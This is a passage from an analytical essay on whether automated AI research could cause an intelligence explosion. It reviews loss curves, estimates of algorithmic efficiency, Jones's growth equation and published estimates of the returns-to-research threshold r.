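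The figures look much less strange over the whole period. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. By the same formula, lowering the loss from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 takes about 200 times the effective compute, which works out to around fourfold growth a year over a little less than four years.

This fits the suggestion in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI was catching up. Industry observers widely believed that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, just after the break, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then did a few progressively larger training runs with computing power it had already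 accumulated. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

If OpenAI was catching up, the steep part of the curve should end once it has used the backlog. If AI is making pretraining research faster, the curve could stay steep or get steeper. Pachocki expects something closer to the second outcome, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, and both could be, since a company can use AI to work through a backlog. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from bigger training runs. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of more spending from the effect of better methods.

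The chart could also be misleading if OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a concern Mowshowitz mentions. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old system and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new system splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well will have an average loss of 1.00. A change like this could make the line before 2026 too flat by hiding real improvement, but it couldn't cause the steep fall two years after the change.

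Ord worries that the whole shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes OpenAI's admission that its test set is small. Ord also objects that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. A single loss figure can hide such differences, which is why *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports loss separately for 546 domains of English and code. Ivanov checked Ord's objection about code on open-weight models and got much the same results from code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection. That makes the objection less likely to be important, although OpenAI's own models could differ.

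### Why the capability scores did not bend too

A sevenfold acceleration in loss should also show up in other measures, but METR found no break at the same time in the ECI or in its own index of capability, the MCI. Techkoll reports a possible explanation that three METR researchers published in December 2026. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason for longer. Benchmark scores depend on both, because benchmarks mostly let a model write as much as it needs. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in their use of extra tokens until 2025 and mainly in prediction after that, while their overall capability rose fairly steadily.

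The researchers call this a hypothesis, but it fits the other evidence. GPT-4o and o3 had the same loss and very different scores, and the time horizon kept growing at the same pace through 2026, when the easy gains from reinforcement learning might have been running out. On this account, capability has grown smoothly because one source of progress took over from another. A third source may not be ready when it is needed, or two sources could peak together and cause a real acceleration.

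Loss also has the opposite weakness, because a company could make large advances without lowering it. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they understand their models better. In discussing this proposal, Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. Ivanov's result suggests that a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, if open-weight models are any guide. If a company changed its training objective, for example to predict several tokens at once, its loss would also be hard to compare with earlier losses.

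### Anthropic's curve and the case for algorithms

Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

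The milder bend at Anthropic supports gw's account of OpenAI, since a company that never fell behind would have less catching up to do. But that account doesn't explain Anthropic's own bend, if it is real.

Kaplan also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. He concludes that most of the recent growth in capability has come from algorithmic progress.

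A run of 10^26 operations is cheap by these companies' standards. An H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost could be several times higher. Even that would be small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

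Most of the money therefore goes to work other than the final training runs of released models, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his other claim, because discovering a training recipe may take much more compute than using it.

Kaplan speaks for a company with an interest in how people measure and regulate its models, and outsiders can't check the figure from the article. But Anthropic would find it hard to keep up a false claim about something so many of its staff know about. If he is right, forecasts that extend only the growth in training compute leave out the larger cause of recent progress.

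Algorithmic progress includes several kinds of improvement, and Patel and Han tried to find out which ones matter. They took one publicly known model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and data. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, or about 1.9-fold a year.

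Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and the results may not carry over to runs of that size. Careful data selection helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Some algorithms instead help more as runs get bigger, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Patel and Han also think efficiency is the wrong way to judge most work on model design. Large runs tend to fail because the numbers inside the network grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. Much of the research has gone into preventing these failures, so its main benefit was to make bigger runs possible.

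Money and algorithms are therefore not fully separate sources of progress. OpenAI's two difficult years illustrate this, if gw is right about them, because the company had the chips but could not use them well until its researchers had solved the problems.

It is also unclear how long these gains can last, because they depend heavily on data. People are not writing another internet's worth of text, and a company can improve its selection from a fixed collection only so far. Synthetic data, which other models generate, might get round this limit. Patel and Han did not test it, but they say they have no particular reason to think it will fail. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that improvements in data are easy to test by trial and error, since a researcher can train on two versions and compare the results. AI could take over this sort of work early, which could speed up progress.

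### Cheaper results and larger bills

Although companies spend more every year, any given level of performance quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

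Prices can fall while companies' bills rise because the two cover different things. Epoch AI tracks the cost of running a model that achieves a fixed score. The companies' bills cover developing models that score higher than any before, plus all customer use of those models. If a task cost $13 last year and costs $1 now, a company whose bill has quadrupled could do 52 times as much of last year's work. In practice, much of the extra capacity goes to longer tasks that were not feasible before and to experiments for the next model.

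Spending on frontier training also helps lower prices. A company first reaches a new score with an expensive model that reasons at length, and only then can it use that model's output to train a smaller one that does nearly as well. Better chips, more efficient software and competition between sellers lower prices further. A 13-fold fall in price is therefore not a 13-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much compute training needs.

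Altman made a similar observation in 2025, estimating that the price of a given capability falls about tenfold a year. This weakens Ord's objection somewhat, because a customer who waits a year pays a small fraction of the frontier price. The objection still holds for the company at the frontier, because the next improvement still costs a multiple of the last and competitors will soon be able to offer the same thing for less.

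Once the models do research, a company could run thirteen AI researchers for what one of the same quality had cost a year earlier, if the price of a fixed level of research ability also fell 13-fold a year. It could instead run fewer copies of a better model. Neither option would help much if each further gain in efficiency took thirteen times as much research as the last.

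## When productivity gains outrun rising research costs

When AI systems do AI research, each advance adds to the supply of research but also makes the next advance harder to find. Progress speeds up if the supply grows faster than the difficulty, and otherwise slows down. The original argument for an intelligence explosion left out this rising difficulty.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, he reasoned, so this machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control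 it.

Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

Good's argument depends on a lot of this sort of optimism. A machine that designs better than people can presumably design a better machine, but perhaps only a slightly better one. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 20% more capable, which designs one that is 10% more capable, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is a better designer than the one before, as Good requires, but none is ever more than 46% more capable than the first.

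The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010) and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This would rule out the shrinking series, but it is a strong assumption. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers a weaker relation, in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Smarter machines then always improve faster than less smart ones, but after time T intelligence has grown only in proportion to T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post describes diminishing returns like these as very plausible for machine design, but not certain.

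### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the problem as one of investment. A system uses its thinking ability to improve itself, and can then use the ability it gains to improve itself further. Yudkowsky calls the gain relative to the ability invested "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compares it with k, the average number of new neutrons per neutron in a chain reaction.

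If k is well below 1, the process fizzles. For example, the gain might grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. A system that puts in 1,000 units of work then gains 6.908 units of ability, and adding those to the next round raises the gain to just 6.915. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, which Yudkowsky describes as roughly Robin Hanson's view. Yudkowsky leans towards a k far above 1, where an AI rewrites its own software long before anyone could build it a new chip factory.

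The historical evidence Yudkowsky collects is mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to keep making equal gains in Elo rating. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He sensibly concludes that people should stop picking a favourite curve from history and instead model the causes, namely how hard each step is and how much ability is available to take it.

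Yudkowsky once asked Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for extrapolating Moore's Law, why his chart continued at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested that building better chips might get harder at the same rate as machines got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a match. He argued that if human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, engineers who run on those computers should take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next, then 4.5, and so on, so computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

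Yudkowsky doesn't offer this as a forecast, and it leaves out any increase in difficulty. The history of chips suggests how much that would change. Going by the figures of Bloom and colleagues, each doubling of chip density makes the next one about 14% more work. The second doubling would then take 10.3 months instead of 9, and the third 5.8 instead of 4.5. The mathematical infinity would arrive after 42 months instead of 36. Rising difficulty hardly matters here, because it grows by 14% while the speed of the engineers grows by 100%. (Real chip engineers also need factories and a great deal of money, neither of which would speed up in the same way.)

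Yudkowsky adds that it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just when AI started doing the research. That is a fair reply to Kurzweil, but progress could fizzle without such a coincidence. The difficulty may have been rising steeply all along, masked by companies hiring ever more researchers.

### Chollet's case for linear progress

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and later the ARC-AGI tests, thinks this has happened in science. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argues that self-improving systems are everywhere and don't explode. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire has more means to expand. In practice, he says, when one part of such a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks, so growth is linear or follows an S-curve.

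Chollet's main example is science, which he considers perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists build on earlier results, but he judges that physics progressed about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that scientific progress was linear even though the number of scientists was growing exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

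Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its many bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. He also argues that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress would surely speed up, though he guesses it might be only fiftyfold because experiments would hold it back.

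The thought experiment is the better reply. Economic growth has come partly from a growing population and a growing number of researchers, so it doesn't show what a fixed research staff would achieve. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, but he blames human bureaucracies. That explanation seems incomplete, because the chip industry also needed 18 times as many researchers, despite intense pressure to deliver.

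Even if Chollet is right about science, his conclusion doesn't follow. Moore's Law fits his description if we measure progress by the number of doublings in chip density, which rose linearly while the number of researchers grew exponentially. But chip density doubled about five times for every doubling in the number of researchers. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each advance adds to the research supply compared with how much harder it makes the next advance, and you can't tell that from a straight line on a chart of progress.

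A later argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, has the same problem. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction improved only linearly as hardware improved exponentially. Thorstad takes this as evidence against the proportionality thesis. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and a feedback loop in AI research depends on how much research the machines can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

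Thorstad has a stronger case against Bostrom's version of the argument. Bostrom calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. As a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum explains, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls rapidly, whereas Thorstad finds that it has been rising. Thorstad is probably right about that, but an intelligence explosion can happen even if recalcitrance rises, as long as research effort rises faster.

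### Deriving the threshold

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, illustrates the comparison with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The model starts with one AI researcher, which runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

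Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down even though the staff keeps doubling. If the two doublings instead take three papers and four and a half, the same researchers need 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, stays steady at exactly twice as many, and slows down above that.

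The more general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of the authors of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it is increasing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent λ allows for stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as much progress. The exponent β represents fishing-out. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which makes the effect of β easier to see:

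growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so growth slows. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to a rising population, which kept increasing the number of researchers.

AI could replace population growth in this equation. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available to run it, C, multiplied by how efficiently it runs:

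L = C × A

Replacing L in Jones's equation with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, only A changes. As A rises, its growth rate rises if r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is less than 1.

Researchers can try to estimate r from past data, before AI does all the work. Suppose research labour grows steadily, as it has in many industries. For efficiency to grow steadily too, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of labour brings r = λ/β doublings of efficiency. Cumulative research effort doubles at the same pace as labour in this case, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

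Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, because 1 + λ − β is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Away from the threshold, Ord's r can differ from the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, for instance, Ord's r is 0.85 and the ratio is 0.8.

### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after full automation takes three months and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and if β is 0.75, r is 0.8.

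Keeping the same pace after efficiency doubles requires L^λ to rise by a factor of 2^β, so labour has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). That factor is 1.78 when β is 0.5 and 2.38 when β is 0.75. Doubling efficiency also doubles labour, which is more than enough when β is 0.5 but not enough when β is 0.75.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed to keep pace after a doubling | 1.78 times as much | 2.38 times as much |
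| Labour that a doubling supplies | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 22 months | 50 months |
| Time for twenty doublings | 34 months | 192 months |

At a constant pace of one doubling every three months, algorithms would become about a thousand times as efficient after 30 months (ten doublings) and about a million times as efficient after 60 months (twenty doublings). When r is 1.2, the model reaches a singularity, where efficiency becomes infinite, at about 45 months, although something would stop the real process before then.

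The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take about 8.4 months when r is 1.2 and 10 months when it is 0.8. Anyone measuring algorithmic efficiency with the usual margin of error would have trouble telling which path a company was on, even though a millionfold gain takes under three years on the first path and sixteen on the second.

Duplication of work makes the difference smaller. If λ were 1, ten doublings would take 19 months instead of 22 when r is 1.2, and 74 months instead of 50 when r is 0.8. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how quickly it does so.

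### If the stock of chips grows

The model holds the number of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could sustain acceleration. But companies are buying chips as fast as they can, so Forethought considers an intelligence explosion more likely than the fixed-chip analysis implies.

In the model, growth in the number of chips matters most when r is a little below 1. Efficiency growth then settles at the rate where the extra chips just offset the rising difficulty. With steady growth in C, efficiency eventually doubles r / (1 − r) times for each doubling of C, or four times if r is 0.8. When computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's new capacity recently has, it doubles about every nine months, so efficiency would eventually double every 2.3 months.

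With the same r of 0.8 that makes each doubling slower on fixed chips, progress would therefore speed up slightly, from one doubling every three months to one every 2.3 months, and then stay at that pace instead of accelerating without limit. If chip purchases stopped, doublings would slow as shown in the table.

The fixed-chip model may also be too optimistic, because it includes chips only as a way to run AI researchers. If those researchers are short of computing power for experiments, doubling their labour will have less effect than the equation implies.

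### If r changes

r is unlikely to stay constant forever, because there is presumably a limit to how good an AI can get on a fixed stock of chips, and r must fall to zero as research approaches that limit. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to be just above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research. People are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and they learn with far less computation than these systems are likely to need.

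A fall in r would matter less if it came after a few doublings. Suppose r is 1.2 for the first five doublings in the worked example and 0.8 from then on. Ten doublings would still take only about 28 months, because the early acceleration would already have made research much faster. If r dropped below 1 before AI took over the research, that acceleration would not happen.

Past estimates of r may also be too high for this purpose. Researchers have always had more chips each year, and some of the best ideas may have been easy to find because nobody could train models that large before. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would lose that source of easy ideas, and r could fall below its historical value as soon as the model begins to apply. But a new approach to AI could bring more easy gains and raise r again.

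### More copies or better researchers

In the equation L = C × A, higher efficiency increases the number of copies of a researcher but doesn't make any of them smarter. Ord therefore objects that the equation models an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

Ord suggests reading the model as a lower bound, since an AI that can make itself more efficient could also try to make itself more intelligent, and would presumably choose the better mix of the two. Greater intelligence may well be worth more than a greater number of minds. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses the game to show how poorly human minds combine their intelligence.

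But the lower bound depends on whether efficiency gains keep producing useful research. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at work that a computer can't grade. Deciding which research question deserves a year of effort is one example. If AI copies stayed poor at such work, A could grow a thousandfold without supplying much more of the labour that research needed.

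The variable A covers efficiency in both training and running a model. The usual estimates measure training efficiency, but the number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Forethought found that both kinds of efficiency improve at roughly similar rates, doubling about every six months. Still, a new method might greatly reduce the compute needed for training without changing the compute needed to run a model, in which case the same chips could run no more AI researchers than before.

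### While people still do part of the work

L = C × A also requires AI to do every part of the research. Until then, people limit the pace. Suppose research consists of many equally time-consuming tasks, all of them necessary, and AI does half of them in almost no time. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. If AI does 80% of the tasks, they get five times as much done, and at 90% it is ten times. (This assumes that people can move freely between tasks. Someone who was hired to write code may not be much good at choosing experiments.)

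If AI became more efficient but never took over the last 10% of research tasks, research labour would stay at ten times the human level, however many copies of the AI were running. The growth rate would then fall with every doubling of efficiency, as it does in Jones's model with a fixed population. This would happen even with an r of 1.2, because efficiency gains could not add research labour while some tasks still required people.

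But while AI is taking over more tasks, research labour can grow faster than efficiency. If r is 0.8, labour has to rise 2.38-fold after each doubling of efficiency to maintain the pace. If the automated share rises from 50% to 80% during one doubling, labour rises 2.5-fold, from twice to five times the human level, and progress speeds up. If the share then rises from 80% to 90% during the next doubling, labour only doubles, and progress slows down.

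Automation can accelerate research for years even when r is below 1. The acceleration ends when the automated share stops rising fast enough, or when AI does all the work and research labour can grow only through better efficiency or more chips.

The change could be especially large around the time of full automation. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. At first, each copy might do much less work than a human expert. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought still expected AI to supply vastly more research labour than people soon afterwards, and guessed that the time it takes efficiency to double might drop from six months to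 one or two months.

If the time algorithmic efficiency takes to double drops from six months to one and a half, research is going four times as fast. When λ is 0.6, this takes about ten times as much labour, because 10^0.6 is about 4. If r is 0.8 and the number of chips is fixed, the pace then declines by about a tenth with each doubling. Efficiency would double 14 times in 45 months before a doubling again took longer than six months, making algorithms about 16,000 times as efficient. At the old pace, it would have doubled seven or eight times in that period.

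Forethought's example of a fizzle is also fast at the start. It uses an r of 0.7, ignores duplicated work and begins with a doubling time of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises 32-fold in about 300 days. In the first year after full automation, a company with an r below 1 could be making faster progress than ever. Its managers would know the process was fizzling out only if they noticed that each doubling was taking longer than the last.

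## Estimates of the returns to AI research effort

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, usually the number of researchers. If r is above 1 once AI does all the research, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating. Most published estimates are a little above 1, with error margins that extend well below 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

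Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the figures for a worked example. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so algorithmic efficiency doubled 1.43 times a year. Headcount at AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT, or 1.26 doublings a year. Dividing 1.43 by 1.26 gives an r of 1.13.

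The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to r values from 2.1 down to 0.66. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with no duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency would take 30% less time than the last with an r of 2.1, and 43% more time with an r of 0.66.

The growth of research inputs is just as uncertain. The 2.4-fold figure comes from a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, which models AI as one sector of an economy in which ideas spill over between sectors. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that number instead raises r from 1.13 to 4.8. Counting the compute used for experiments as a research input lowers r from 1.13 to 0.86, because compute spending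 has grown faster than staff and the combined input grows about 3.2-fold a year.

Which of these is right depends partly on where a company's ideas come from. If many come from universities and competitors, the growth in its own headcount overstates the growth in the relevant research effort, so r is higher than an estimate based on headcount. Whether to count compute depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

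The efficiency figure also covers an earlier period (2012 to 2023) than the headcount figure, which starts in late 2022, when companies began hiring very quickly. The simple ratio equals r only if both quantities have been growing steadily for some time. After a hiring boom, efficiency growth takes a while to catch up, and until it does, the ratio is lower than r.

### Published values of r

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the best-known estimates in 2024, for several kinds of software with long records of improvement. They used the number of researchers in each field as the research input and estimated its relationship to software improvement statistically, instead of dividing one average by another. Davidson and Houlden published further estimates in 2025, followed by Ho and Parker Whitfill later that year. The table combines values that Forethought and Tadepalli report.

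| Field | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.6 | |
| Satisfiability solvers | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
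| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Satisfiability solvers check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once.)

Only the estimate for chess has a central value below 1, and only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. These results would support the case for an intelligence explosion if the data behind them were better. A count of researchers doesn't show whether the average researcher became more or less able as the field grew. The vision estimates also cover only the efficiency of training a model, not the efficiency of running it.

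In Forethought's 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the vision result as their main evidence and add a much cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for large datasets became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That makes r about 4, though they advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

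Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimates upwards. Methods that make a model run faster and changes made after pretraining, such as worked examples and better software around the model, multiply the gains from better pretraining. They think this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. An r that high would have a precedent, since the cost of computing on AI chips halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending.

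Eth and Davidson's final adjustment, which allows for a fixed stock of chips, goes the other way and lowers their range to about 0.5 to 2. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1. None of the three adjustments comes from a fitted model, and each is larger than the distance between the vision estimate and the threshold, so the conclusion depends on their judgment at least as much as on the data.

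### How fast algorithms improve

The next table gives estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The last column shows the r each would imply if research inputs grew 2.4-fold a year.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Efficiency doubles every | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.1 |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.1 |
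| Running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 7 months | 1.3 |
| Progress inferred from time horizons | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months | 1.5 |
| Progress inferred from many benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.0 |

The highest figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025). Tadepalli notes that the paper attributes slightly more of the yearly growth in capability to software than to training compute. If compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, software contributed the equivalent of slightly more than 5-fold, which is close to the headline figure. Benchmark scores also benefit from reinforcement learning and better data, so it makes sense that this estimate is higher than the one for pretraining alone.

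All these figures have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for the time-horizon estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's own estimate is a weighted average of four figures. Half the weight goes to the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The pretraining and image-recognition figures get a sixth each. The last sixth goes to a much lower estimate of 9% a year, which includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of compute. The average is 2.5-fold a year, and dividing by the growth in staff gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Without the lowest estimate, r would be 1.26.

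In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both that r is above 1 and that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this takeover from the time horizon and from how long research-like tasks take people, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. The central estimate for this second condition is 3.45, well above the required 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli points out that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how wide a range one chooses for each input. The finding that the first condition, efficiency, was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases is more robust.

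### Algorithms that need scale

The estimate of 9% a year comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which casts doubt on most of the other estimates. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had measured between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

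Most components made training less than twice as efficient, and their gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the gains should have made the modern network 21.7 times as efficient as the design it replaced, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when Gundlach and colleagues tested all the components together. Generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and other improvements raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

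Gundlach and colleagues found most of the efficiency gain by comparing models at different scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017, which read text one token at a time. The models came in several sizes, up to about 29 million weights. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Loss falls faster with compute in Transformers, so their advantage keeps growing as training runs get bigger, even without new inventions.

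Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe for balancing weights and data, whose benefit also grows with scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured logarithmically.

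The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. They assume that this design makes a Transformer twice as efficient at any size. Algorithmic efficiency in this series grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over them is always twofold. All the apparent growth comes from larger training runs.

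This matters for r because a fixed stock of chips would not allow training runs to keep growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the effect from an earlier version of the MIT figures. With the historical growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, they became only 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months. Assuming research inputs grew 2.4-fold a year, using the slower rate lowers r from 1.4 to 0.7.

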